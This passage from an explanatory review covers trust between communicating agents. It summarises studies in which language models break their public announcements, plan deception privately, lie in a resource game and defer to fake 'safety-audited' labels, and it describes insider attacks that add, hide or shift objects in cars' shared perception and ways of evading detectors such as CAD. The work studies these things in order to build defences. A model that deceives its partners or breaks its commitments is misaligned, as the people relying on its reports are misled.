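Two equal partners therefore gain about 41%. If one is only a fifth as sensitive as the other, the pair reaches 1.2/√2, or 85%, of the better partner's sensitivity. The pair breaks even when the weaker partner is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, times as sensitive as the better one. The pair could avoid any loss by multiplying each confidence by that person's sensitivity, which would give a joint sensitivity of √(s₁² + s₂²). With a partner a fifth as sensitive, that is a gain of 2%, so the weaker partner's report still helps slightly if the receiver knows how sensitive that partner is.

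People seem reluctant to make that correction. *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (Mahmoodi et al., 2015) reports a similar task with pairs in Denmark, Iran and China. The less accurate partners gave their own opinions too much weight and the more accurate ones gave theirs too little, so each pair behaved as if its members were nearly equally accurate. The bias persisted when the researchers told the pairs how accurate each member was, and when they paid them for joint accuracy. A driver who knows that another driver has poor eyesight may therefore still give that driver's report too much weight.

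### Language models in the sender's role

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the sender's role in the Crawford–Sobel model. In each prompt, they stated the true state (a number between 0 and 1), the interest gap b and the payoffs, and asked for one message. They first ran 12,000 calls on four models, following a plan fixed in advance. They then added more prompts and four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, for a total of 39,569 calls.

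The researchers scored the messages by dividing the range of states into 20 equal parts and measuring how far each message narrowed down which part held the true state. Scores run from 0, if the messages convey nothing, to 1, if they always identify the part. The table converts the gaps to the crossing's scale of 0 to 50 km/h. Its figures exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages.

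| Gap in km/h | b | Most intervals in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information the models conveyed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 4.5 |

Like people, the models conveyed less information as the gap grew, but far more than the equilibrium allows. They usually announced the true state plus the gap, b. With no gap, every model reported the state exactly, and at b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of the state plus b. The results were almost the same whether the prompt instructed the model to maximise its own payoff or stressed honesty.

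Suppose the watching car behaves this way with a gap of 6 km/h. When slowing by 20 km/h is best, it announces 26. A receiver that knows the habit and the gap subtracts 6 and slows by 20. One that takes the number literally slows by 26, as the sender wanted.

Even the literal receiver does fairly well here: it is always 6 km/h off, while a receiver in the best equilibrium for this gap has a typical error of about 9 km/h. But that comparison treats slowing too much and slowing too little as equally bad, and the benchmark included only senders that wanted a higher action. If a model shifted its report by the same amount for a sender that wanted less braking, it would announce 14 km/h when 20 was needed, and a trusting receiver would enter the crossing too fast.

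The receiver in this benchmark was a statistical formula that Hasani Balyani and colleagues fitted to the messages after collecting them. It learned from true states paired with reports, so it could correct for any consistent exaggeration. With such a receiver, the sender does better by revealing everything than by following the equilibrium. At b = 0.12, its average loss is 0.0144 if it reveals everything and 0.0496 if it uses the two equilibrium intervals. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark therefore can't show whether these models would stay informative if vagueness helped the sender.

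The reasoning models could produce the strategic intervals when the prompt stated how many intervals the equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the gap, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%. The four models without reasoning almost never did. At b = 0.04, where the upper two boundaries should be 0.18 and 0.51, GPT-5.5's estimated boundaries were 0.1803 and 0.5118.

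That success could have come from calculation or recall, since the formula is standard and has probably appeared in training data. To find out which, the researchers also gave the models an interval count too high for any equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and gave an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, while every other model did so in 2% or fewer. GPT-5.5 used the false count and sent labels such as "Interval 9", so its earlier success could have come from either calculation or recall.

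The same messages show how a receiver can go wrong without being deceived. The original formula used the first number in each message as its value, so "Interval 7" became 7 and a range from 0.51 to 0.74 became 0.51. It therefore classed GPT-5.5 at b = 0.01 as a sender with only two distinct messages, although the model had stated one of the seven correct intervals in 80% of cases. The team noticed only when it checked the text of the messages.

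### Models that break their promises

Language models look much less forthcoming in other experiments. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-shot games. Each model saw every player's announcement, including its own, and then chose its action in private. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Another language model rated 20,428 of their explanations and found no sign in most of them that the models realised they were breaking a promise.

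The researchers wrote the announcements in that experiment, so the models might not have treated them as their own commitments. In a second study by Shi and others, *When Agents Lie* (2026), the models wrote their own. Groups of five models played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, a model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, saw the others' announcements and then acted. Models still acted against their announcements, at rates from 0% to 98.6% depending on the model and the game. Where the rates were highest, in more than 90% of cases the model had already stated in its private plan that it intended to do so.

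How often the models broke their promises depended heavily on the game. In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so a player who believes the others' promises of high effort has good reason to keep her own. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in this game, and GPT-5.2 broke its word 15.3% of the time. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally, and each gains by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others do. GPT-5.2 broke its word 96.7% of the time in that game. This fits Farrell and Rabin's point that a promise is credible if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it.

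Broken promises don't always do harm, though. Llama-4-Maverick broke 98.4% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. Its groups earned an average of 2.99 each, compared with 2.00 for the GPT-5.2 groups, which ordered the expensive dish. A partner that knew this habit could have predicted Llama's order very well. Some models changed with experience. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of this game but only 6% in the second.

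In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as non-binding. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Two cars from different manufacturers could likewise interpret "I will yield" differently unless a standard defined what the message commits the sender to.

Models have also misstated their plans in a game about sharing natural resources. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) let agents declare which neighbour they would attack next. Some agents lied even when their instructions did not give them permission to. Explicit permission mainly increased bluffing and diversion, and had less effect on outright betrayal. The declarations still seem to have been useful, because they lowered the risk that agents would die out, although the attacks continued.

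A model's messages can also be a poor guide to its actions without being false. Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, simulated a trading firm in which a manager reviewed two traders and divided 2 units of capital between them. When the firm's founder attached consequences to performance, the average difference between the traders' shares rose from 0.55 to 0.85. Only 0.3% of the manager's messages explicitly threatened to take capital away. When a review was clearly positive or negative and the trader's capital changed, the change usually matched the review, so the researchers describe the risk as understatement rather than deception. They tested a single model and searched for threats with a fixed list of phrases, which missed at least three threats of dismissal.

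### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the studies counted different things. In the benchmark, a model that announces the state plus its gap scores as highly informative, even though the number is false, because a receiver can work back to the truth. By the same measure, a promise that a model always breaks in the same way could be as useful as one it keeps. The promise studies count any mismatch as a broken promise, so nearly all the reports at b = 0.01 would be lies by their standard.

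Whether a message reports a fact or makes a promise also matters. The benchmark's sender reports a fact it can't change and then has nothing more to do, while a player who has made a promise still has to act, and several of the games reward acting differently from what the player announced. The simulated firm offers some evidence that models are more careful with facts. Zhang and colleagues had each trader report its position, which the manager could not check. They found 4 false reports in 1,200 when reports could influence the trader's capital and 23 in 1,200 when they couldn't, but did not establish that lying would have benefited the trader in either case. The traders withheld useful information from each other somewhat more often. In one version of the firm, any pressure from the founder raised the rate of withholding from 1.7% to 6.1%.

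Senders in the benchmark also had nothing to gain from being vague, whereas diners gain from ordering the expensive dish whatever the others order. The models' honesty about the state and their broken promises may therefore both be responses to incentives, though this doesn't explain why Llama announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. A better test would have the same models report facts to a receiver they could profit from misleading.

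Messages can also help joint action without being strictly honest, by making each agent more predictable. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) play four simple games for ten rounds. Without messages, the models switched actions between consecutive rounds 63.8% of the time. When each model sent one sentence before acting, the rate fell to 18.9%. Messages made play more stable in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and less stable in five. Average payoffs rose in all four games.

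Much of this improvement came from two models, Qwen and Granite, which alternated between their two actions more than 90% of the time when they could not communicate. Lorè and colleagues measured whether an agent repeated its last action, so a model that broke the same promise in every round would count as perfectly steady. That steadiness may be enough for a partner who has already watched the model for several rounds, but two cars that meet once have only the promise to go on.

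### Models as receivers

A good receiver has to judge how likely a report is to be true and also choose what to do with it. Chu and Huang (2026) tested this choice in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, using 324 scenarios in which a model worked with an imperfect partner. In each scenario, the model made three successive decisions, such as whether to rely on the partner, check its work, help it or take over. The rules included every cost and probability, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each step. Of the seven models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, choosing correctly 99.0% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst, at 80.9%.

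The models often bought checks that were not worth the cost. In 32 scenarios the best opening move was to check nothing, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought a check in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Together, the seven models bought 108 such checks, and for 61 of them no result could have led to a better decision. In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a check that cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by only about 0.05. Some models also skipped checks that were worth buying. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, skipped 8 of 42.

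Models also tended to miss what they could learn from ordinary work. In one scenario, a model could reserve the routes that two advisers recommended or follow one adviser alone. Reserving both had a slightly lower expected cost at first (1.837 versus 1.860), but it would show only that at least one route had worked, whereas following one adviser would show whether that adviser was reliable. Over all three decisions, following one adviser had the lower expected cost (8.681 versus 9.282). In 15 scenarios with this kind of trade-off, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the option with the lower immediate cost 14 times. It did much better when the same information came as an explicit audit, which it bought in all seven matching cases.

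Giving the receiver the right probabilities reduced these mistakes only slightly. When Chu and Huang did this in 24 of the scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. At least for weaker models, having the correct probability that a pedestrian is present would not guarantee a correct decision about braking.

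### Track records

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use a partner's history. They gave a model two peers' answers to five earlier questions, which one peer always got right and the other always got wrong, followed by both peers' answers to a new question. After training two small models on this task, they swapped the peers so the one with the good record now gave the wrong answer. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. When the peers also showed their reasoning, accuracy changed by between −5.4 and +2.7 percentage points, which suggests the models were judging the current answers and largely ignoring the record.

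In this test, neglecting their peers' track records protected the models, just as it would protect a receiver from a sender that builds up trust to exploit it. But the models were still swayed by their peers' answers, and accuracy fell from over 80% to below 50% when both peers were wrong. Zhou and colleagues improved performance by splitting the task in two. The model first saw only the history and summarized each peer's reliability, then used that summary to judge the new answers. For one untrained model that saw only the peers' final answers to programming problems, this raised accuracy from 50.0% to 75.7%.

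Both models in the swapping test had about 3 billion parameters, and larger models can make good use of a record. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had three copies of a model play a series of escape-room games with a scripted partner. Each agent knew the answer to one of four puzzles and could pay a coin to check another agent's answer. Chen compared how often each model checked with and without memory of earlier games. When the partner was always right, memory reduced checks by about 60% to 85% in four of the six models. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went only from 6.2 to 5.7.

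After the partner made a mistake, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed more of their checks at that partner, while the two Claude models rechecked the whole team. Trust returned more slowly than it had formed. The timing of mistakes also mattered. After two mistakes in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the partner, compared with 24% when the two mistakes were far apart. The Beta count described earlier would produce the same trust estimate in both cases, and a count that gave more weight to recent events would produce a lower estimate for the spread-out mistakes, since one of them was more recent. But the models' reaction is reasonable if errors come in bursts, as they would from a camera with a dirty lens.

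### Credentials

A receiver who doesn't know a sender's track record may rely on the sender's credentials. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 models questions that each could answer correctly alone, then showed them seven scripted peers who all gave the same wrong answer. With no information about the peers, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. This rose to 23.5% when the prompt described both the model and its peers as safety-aligned or safety-audited. It was 19.6% when the prompt described only the peers this way and didn't mention the model's own status.

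It can be reasonable to trust a source more when it has good credentials. But here the credential was a label in a prompt, which any sender could claim. Even a genuine credential is weak evidence that a particular answer is correct, just as a certificate on a vehicle message is weak evidence that the message is correct.

The models' response to a dissenter is harder to defend. When one of the seven peers gave the right answer but lacked the credential, the models followed the wrong majority even more often, 35.8% of the time, although the wrong answer now had fewer votes and the right answer had one. This would make sense only if peers without the credential were usually wrong. In Solomon Asch's classic experiments with people, which Soffer and colleagues use for comparison, a single dissenter cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%.

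Meaningless group labels also affected whether models followed a majority. Models in "Group Blue" followed a wrong majority 16.4% of the time when it came from their own group and 4.2% of the time when it came from "Group Green". An attacker who could choose the sender's label on a message could therefore influence such a receiver without changing the report.

### What happens under a deadline

These tests of language models counted rounds or decisions, and none gave the receiver a time limit in seconds. This gap matters because one of the most effective remedies, reasoning before answering, takes time. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason first, conformity to a wrong majority of unlabelled peers fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. They ran the credential tests without reasoning. A car with a tenth of a second between messages could hardly wait for a model to write out its reasoning,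 so the results without reasoning are probably the better guide to such a receiver.

Chen's escape room came closest to imposing a deadline. The group escaped only if someone volunteered the full password, and a wrong password killed the volunteer. But if nobody volunteered in a round, the game eliminated one agent at random, so delaying to make more checks was also dangerous. The model that formed trust fastest and committed to its decisions scored highest in every scenario in which the partner made mistakes. The model that never learned to trust scored lowest in all of those scenarios, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for not deciding.

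## What harm can one false report do to vehicles that share perception?

A language model can at least consider whether to believe a partner's message, but a car that receives sensor data often has no separate step for this. Its software merges the data with what its own sensors detect 10 to 20 times a second, and the planner uses the merged data. A false report can therefore change the expected positions of other road users, even though the planner never receives the report separately.

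Engineers call this sharing cooperative perception, and they call the merging step fusion. The harm a false report can do depends partly on what the vehicles send each other.

### Raw data, feature maps and object lists

A sender can transmit its raw sensor data, usually the cloud of points from a LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses. The receiver adds these points to its own before looking for objects. Hu and colleagues treat this as close to the upper limit of accuracy, because a second viewpoint can supply missing evidence for a small or half-hidden object. But in *From Threat to Trust*, Wang, Muller and colleagues (2025) estimate that one LiDAR frame takes about 4 megabytes. At ten frames a second, every car would send 320 megabits per second, which they consider far too much for the available radio spectrum.

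A finished object list is much smaller. *SGCP* (2026) reports less than 1 kilobyte per object, so sending a list of ten objects ten times a second takes less than 0.8 megabits per second. But the receiver gets only what the sender's detector found. If a few laser pulses hit a child but the detector missed her, the list won't include her.

A feature map is a grid laid over the road. A neural network in the sending car fills each cell with numbers that summarise what the sensors picked up there, and the receiver's network blends this grid with its own before detecting objects. Most research uses feature maps because they keep more detail than a list of detected objects and compress well. They work best when the vehicles have similar equipment. *CoLC* (2026) reports that when the equipment differs, sharing feature maps can, in extreme cases, give worse detection than not sharing at all.

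Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026) point out in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* that the current European and American standards use object lists. Much of the research on attacks concerns feature maps, so its results don't carry over directly to cars built to those standards.

### When honest data makes driving worse

Shared data can mislead a car even if every sender is honest. Mohammadisarab and colleagues simulated a motorway on which half the vehicles exchanged object lists. A car relying on its own sensors correctly located only about 71% of the vehicles within 50 metres, because other traffic blocked its view. Perfect shared data raised this to 98%. Satellite positioning errors of around 2 metres lowered that share by only about 3%, but also produced ghosts, detections of vehicles that don't exist. On average there was about one ghost for each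 50 metres of distance from the car, and about four when the sensors were also inaccurate.

Many ghosts come from a failure to match detections. For example, two cars may report the same van at positions a few metres apart. If the receiver's software doesn't match the reports, it records two vans. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, found some ghosts even when the shared data was accurate. They also found that as more vehicles shared data, cars detected more of the real traffic but located it less precisely.

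In *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how such errors affect the driving of a simulated car that used each of four systems to share perception with roadside sensors. They used only routes that the car completed without a violation when it had perfect perception. They either delayed the shared data by half a second to a second, or introduced errors of up to 0.6 metres along each axis in the sender's position and up to 0.6 degrees in its orientation. The table gives the driving scores, which combine how much of the route the car completed with penalties for crashes and other violations. Higher scores are better, and the same car without any shared data scored 69.1.

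| System | Normal data | Delayed data | Displaced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 77.1 | 72.9 | 64.2 |
| Object lists | 78.9 | 71.2 | 74.3 |
| Feature maps (F-Cooper) | 75.9 | 71.2 | 62.5 |
| Feature maps (V2X-ViT) | 81.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 |

With normal data, every system did better than the car driving alone. In three of the eight degraded tests, the car would have done better alone. It crashed on 42.1% of routes in each of those three tests, compared with 36.8% when driving alone. All the crash rates are consistent with a total of 19 routes, so the difference is probably one extra crash. The drops in driving score are better evidence of harm.

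Delayed data mostly caused the car to miss objects, while displaced data mostly caused it to put them in the wrong place. In one run, a pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstruction. The car stopped in time with correct positions, but with displaced data it misjudged the pedestrian's position and collided. The delays tested were long, roughly six to eleven times the 89 milliseconds that Qu and colleagues measured between sensing and planning. The position errors were ordinary, since 0.6 metres is well below the satellite error in the motorway simulation.

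### Why a valid signature doesn't help

An attacker without valid credentials can jam the radio, but Wang and colleagues note that the victim still has its own sensors. Jamming reduces what the victim can detect without adding false objects. An insider, such as a car whose owner has altered the software or one that somebody else has taken over, can do more harm because other vehicles accept its data.

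A signature shows who sent a message but not whether it is true, so it doesn't stop an insider who changes the data before their own car signs it. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about network security in general, which protects data only once the car packages it for sending. The signature does link the false report to a credential, which is useful in a later audit but doesn't help the car that has to brake when the report arrives.

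*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) describes simulations of 76 attacks on vehicles that exchange messages about themselves, such as their position and speed. The attacks on speed and forward motion had the worst effect, with 105 collisions compared with 66 when nobody attacked. In one case, a nearly stopped car accelerated into the stationary car that was sending the messages. Flooding the network took far more messages (234,637) but ended with 65 collisions.

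These totals are a rough measure, because traffic with 66 collisions and no attacker is already unusually dangerous. Attacks can also cause collisions without raising the total. When the researchers combined the attacks, the total was the same as without any, although they linked seven of the collisions to an attack. False reports that slow traffic down may prevent some crashes while causing others.

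### Adding, removing and shifting objects

A false report can add, remove or move an object. An added pedestrian makes the car brake or swerve unnecessarily, while the car may not brake at all for a pedestrian the report has removed. Moving an object can cause either error. The car brakes for a parked van that the report wrongly places in its path, and it may drive into one that the report wrongly places outside it.

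Under the assumptions made for the crossing, deleting a real pedestrian from the shared perception once does as much harm as adding a nonexistent one a hundred times. That comparison omits the risk that a driver close behind may hit a car that brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there.

The harm an insider can do depends on the level of sharing. Zhang and colleagues tested attacks that added vehicles to the victim's perception or removed them, using 300 simulated scenarios for each. Three to five cars, including the attacker, shared data, and the target was within 30 metres of the victim.

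| What the vehicles share | Success in adding a vehicle | Success in removing a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Object lists | 98.7% | 0.3% |

An attacker can easily add a vehicle to an object list by reporting it. Attempts to remove one almost always failed, because an honest car usually saw the target and reported it. The crossing has no other honest car to do this, so if only the watching car can see the pedestrian, it can remove her by leaving her off its list. The 0.3% in the table therefore doesn't show that removal is unlikely in this situation, where a shared report is most valuable.

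The other figures somewhat overstate the attacker's success. An added vehicle counted as a success if the detection overlapped the intended spot at all, and the average overlap was only about half with raw data and feature maps. Losing a tenth of all messages also reduced the success rate by 10% to 20%. But pedestrians were easier to remove than vehicles because fewer laser pulses hit them.

For a more realistic test, the same team recorded data from three LiDAR-equipped cars at Mcity, a mock town for vehicle testing at the University of Michigan. They applied the attacks to the recordings and ran Baidu's Apollo driving software on the results, so no real car braked or crashed. In one recording the victim was turning right on a green light, more than 30 metres from the attacker. With raw data the attacker could hardly place a ghost directly in front of the victim, but it could create one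 that seemed to be driving towards the victim's path. The ghost appeared in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped to let it pass.

In another recording, the victim was pulling out of a parking place as a vehicle came up from behind. The attack hid that vehicle for 45 frames and failed in the last five. By then the victim could no longer stop in time, and Apollo reported a collision.

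### Removing objects the car can see for itself

When vehicles share feature maps, a false report may make a car miss an object in plain view that it would have detected alone. Wang and colleagues attacked four systems in which the fusion network learns how much attention to give each sender's data. The network normally favours the vehicle with the best view, but false data that draws most of the attention can outweigh the true data, including data from the victim's own sensors.

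In tests on OPV2V, a standard collection of simulated recordings from several cars, the attack removed chosen objects about 99% of the time. It did equally well when the aim was to remove as many objects as possible. The changes it needed were only about 1% as large as those in earlier attacks, and the attacker didn't have to know which other cars were sending data to the victim.

This is a stronger result than removing a pedestrian nobody else can see, because here sharing leaves the car worse informed than it would have been alone. The planner that Qu and colleagues tested doesn't have this weakness, since received detections never make it drive faster. The 99% refers to objects missing from the detector's output, not to crashes. Many of those objects would not have been in the car's path, and missing an object briefly may not change how the car drives.

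### How half a metre becomes a lane change

Large false changes are the easiest to notice, so *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies an attacker that shifts the reported position of a real, visible vehicle by at most half a metre per frame. A four-metre car reported half a metre from its true position still mostly overlaps that position, so checks for conflicting detections tend to accept the error. An error this small would hardly affect the driving if it lasted only one frame.

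The harm arises in the software that uses the detections. A tracker links detections from successive frames into a path and estimates the vehicle's speed and direction. A predictor then extends the path, in this study by two seconds. The tracker smooths away much of the random error, which changes direction from frame to frame, but it treats deliberate shifts as movement because they all point the same way.

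Suppose a car in the next lane is driving straight ahead, but false data moves it a little closer in each frame. In simplified form, the predicted error is

error now + false sideways speed × time ahead

If the tracker places the car 1.4 metres from its true position and wrongly shows it drifting sideways at 1 metre per second, then after two seconds its predicted position will be off by 1.4 + 1 × 2 = 3.4 metres. That is about the width of a lane, so the victim vehicle brakes because its planner predicts that the car will cut in. Zhang and colleagues found that shifts of half a metre per frame led to about 1.4 metres of tracking error, which in turn led to an average prediction error of roughly 3 to 5 metres.

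To see whether a car would act on such predictions, they ran a closed-loop simulation, in which the victim's reactions change what happens next. In 12 runs, the attacker shifted a vehicle from the adjacent lane towards the victim's lane on a clear road. The victim braked without cause in nine of them, losing on average 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second. This braking is roughly half as hard as the full braking assumed at the crossing, but still sudden for a driver following closely.

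In ten other runs, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the victim's lane and the attacker made it appear to be out of the way. The victim braked late in four of them, and the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. At 22 km/h, a car travels about nine metres in 1.5 seconds and needs less than three metres to stop under hard braking, so a car with nearly 1.5 seconds left has lost safety margin but can still stop. In the worst run, the car was still travelling at 22 km/h when it was 0.1 seconds and about 60 centimetres from a collision, too close to stop.

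Both percentages are uncertain because there were so few runs. If the runs were a random sample of such situations, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 43% to 95% for needless braking and 12% to 74% for late braking. The experiment still shows that errors this small can get through every step from detection to braking.

Zhang and colleagues chose visible targets partly because they think false objects in a blind spot rarely matter. In one example they cite from earlier work, the nearest false object was more than 20 metres from the victim, and they argue that hidden areas tend to be several lanes away. The crossing is an exception, because the parked truck hides the stretch of road the car is about to enter. An attacker there doesn't need small shifts, since the approaching car can't compare the report with anything it sees.

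### How far these results apply

These studies used simulation and prepared test data rather than attacking cars in traffic, and Hu and colleagues find the same across the whole field. Simulations and recordings from real roads can give quite different results. In the simulated recordings that Zhang and colleagues used, the attack brought the predicted path of the other vehicle within three metres of the victim in 19% to 50% of cases, depending on the system and on what the attacker knew, compared with 7% to 11% in real recordings. This may be partly because the vehicles in the real recordings were farther apart to begin with, with a typical closest distance of about 7 metres instead of 4.6.

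The researchers also picked situations that suited the attack. Every simulated recording had a moving vehicle close to the victim, and the 102 cases came from only 13 driving scenarios. The attack's success rate when a suitable target is near is much higher than the chance that a false report will endanger a car on an average trip.

Most attacks on feature maps assume that the attacker knows the victim's perception model. Wang and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that manufacturers may share models so that their cars can work together, and that an attacker could extract a model from a captured car or a software update. Exact knowledge doesn't seem essential, though. Their attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time when they prepared it on a different model. Zhang and colleagues moved vehicles to roughly the intended place in 87.5% of cases when the victim's network differed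 from the attacker's, although both networks translated their data into a common format. They tested open research software, and commercial systems may have undisclosed defences.

Few cars on the road share perception today, so a driver is less likely to meet an attacker, but also less likely to have another sharing car nearby that detects the same objects. In the motorway simulation, where half the vehicles shared data, an average of 3.4 of them detected each object, so a false omission by one would usually have made no difference. If only one car in twenty shared data, the attacker would often be the only source. More honest cars would help most with object lists, where one true report is enough to keep a pedestrian on the combined list. They help much less with feature maps. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the average overlap between the shifted vehicle and the attacker's intended position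 was 0.60 when honest cars were within 10 metres, compared with 0.63 when they were farther away.

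## Which checks catch false perception reports in time?

Honest cars nearby protect a receiver only if it can use their data to detect a false report. The receiver has to compare a report with something the attacker doesn't control, such as another car's view of the same place, the previous frame, or what the sender should have been able to see. The check also has to be quick, because at ten frames a second, new data arrives every 100 milliseconds.

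### Maps of free and occupied ground

Zhang and colleagues, who measured how easily an insider could add or remove a vehicle, also built a defence called CAD (Collaborative Anomaly Detection). Each car turns its LiDAR scan into a map of the ground. The map marks clusters of points above the road as occupied, the ground between the sensor and the nearest cluster in each direction as free, and everything behind a cluster or more than about 50 metres away as unknown. The car broadcasts this map and each object's motion, so that a receiver can adjust maps made at slightly different moments to a common time.

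The receiver then compares the cars' maps. If one car marks a place as free and another marks it as occupied, the receiver treats it as unknown unless its own map covers it. Next, it compares the objects in the fused data with the combined map. An object on free ground is probably fake, and an occupied patch with no object suggests that someone has removed one from the data. An attacker can forge its own map to match its false report, but the falsehood still has to appear in the fused result, where an honest car's map can contradict it.

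Each map is about 10 kilobytes, and the whole process takes 92 milliseconds, which only just fits between two frames. CAD's headline detection rate is 91.5%, with a false alarm rate below 3%. The results for each type of attack the team designed are lower, between 81% and 84%.

In the Mcity recordings, the warnings came early enough, at least 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking. A car at 50 km/h covers about 21 metres in that time and needs about 14 metres to stop. In the right-turn recording, the ghost was in the victim's blind spot, but a third car could see that the place was empty. In the recording where the victim pulled out of a parking place, the victim's own LiDAR had detected the vehicle missing from the fused data, and the warning came 2.1 seconds before the collision.

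CAD does worse with pedestrians. A person takes up so little ground that ordinary errors in the maps can look like a conflict, and the false alarm rate rises to about 14%. In the tests where the attacker removed pedestrians, CAD flagged 38% of all missing objects, but the missing objects include ordinary misses beyond the range of the maps.

At least one honest car also has to see the spot. In simulated scenes where three to five cars shared data, the honest cars' maps covered on average 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim and 99.9% within 10 metres. The gaps are in places like the ground behind a parked truck, and the better coverage within 10 metres comes too late for a car doing 50 km/h, which can't stop in that distance.

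Testing each scan separately for physical impossibilities would avoid the need for a witness. A method called CARLO looks for laser pulses that seem to have passed through a solid object. It detected one type of attack 78% of the time, with 4% false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues made the false scans physically consistent, CARLO did little better than guessing, and more than 70% of the attacks still succeeded.

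### How the maps help an attacker

The maps that expose a false object also show every participant, including the attacker, which places no vehicle can see well. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this. The attack represents the vehicles as points in a graph, where the link between two points measures how closely those vehicles' maps agree. A neural network uses a short sequence of these graphs to predict where a false object is least likely to be contradicted two frames later.

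Placing false objects this way cut CAD's success rate from 83.5% to 32.0% and raised its false alarm rate from 0.8% to 9.1%. Its success rate against removals fell much less, from 90.1% to 78.2%, probably because an attacker can choose where to put a false object but has to remove a real one from wherever it is.

Keeping the maps private would help only partly, because Tao and colleagues can also estimate them from the feature maps that vehicles share for fusion. It would also weaken the defence. In the CAD tests, detection of false objects fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and detection of missing objects by about 14 points, when a car could use only its own map.

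### Trying different groups of partners

An earlier defence, ROBOSAC, needs no maps. The receiver picks a few partners at random, fuses their data with its own, and compares the objects detected in the fused data with those it detects alone. It accepts the result if the two lists are similar enough and otherwise tries another group.

The number of tries needed to find an honest pair grows quickly with the share of attackers. With one attacker among five partners, six in ten possible pairs are honest, so the search takes 1.7 tries on average. With three attackers, only one pair in ten is honest, and the average rises to ten tries. Wang and colleagues measured 0.3 to 1 second of extra computing per frame on their test vehicle, and three to ten newer frames arrive in that time.

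Partners are useful because they see what the receiver can't, but the more they add, the less the fused result resembles what the receiver sees alone. A comparison threshold strict enough to catch small lies therefore also rejects honest help. When the attacker tried to remove a single object, ROBOSAC kept it in the detections in fewer than 8% of frames with three of the four fusion systems that Wang and colleagues tested. It did much better when the attacker tried to remove everything, leaving only 6% to 13% of objects missing.

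### Comparing the shared features

Wang and colleagues built their own defence, LUCIA, into the fusion step that their attack exploits. LUCIA shrinks each vehicle's feature map by averaging blocks of neighbouring cells, then measures how far each map differs from every other one. If Dᵢ is the sum of these differences for vehicle i, then

trust in vehicle i = 1 − exp(Dᵢ) / [exp(D₁) + exp(D₂) + … + exp(Dₙ)]

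The lower a vehicle's score, the less attention the fusion network gives it. Suppose the receiver's map and an honest partner's map differ by 1, and the attacker's map differs from each of them by 6. The differences sum to 7 for the receiver, 7 for the partner and 12 for the attacker. Their scores are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, so the attacker's data has little influence.

The formula depends on most vehicles being honest. If a second attacker with data similar to the first's replaces the honest partner, the receiver disagrees with both and gives its own sensors a score of 0.01. With only two vehicles, as at the crossing, the two differ from each other equally, so both score 0.5. Wang and colleagues tested one attacker at a time and leave collusion to future work. CAD depends less on the number of honest vehicles, because a single honest map can reveal a conflict, and a second attacker lowered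 its detection rate by only about 5% on average.

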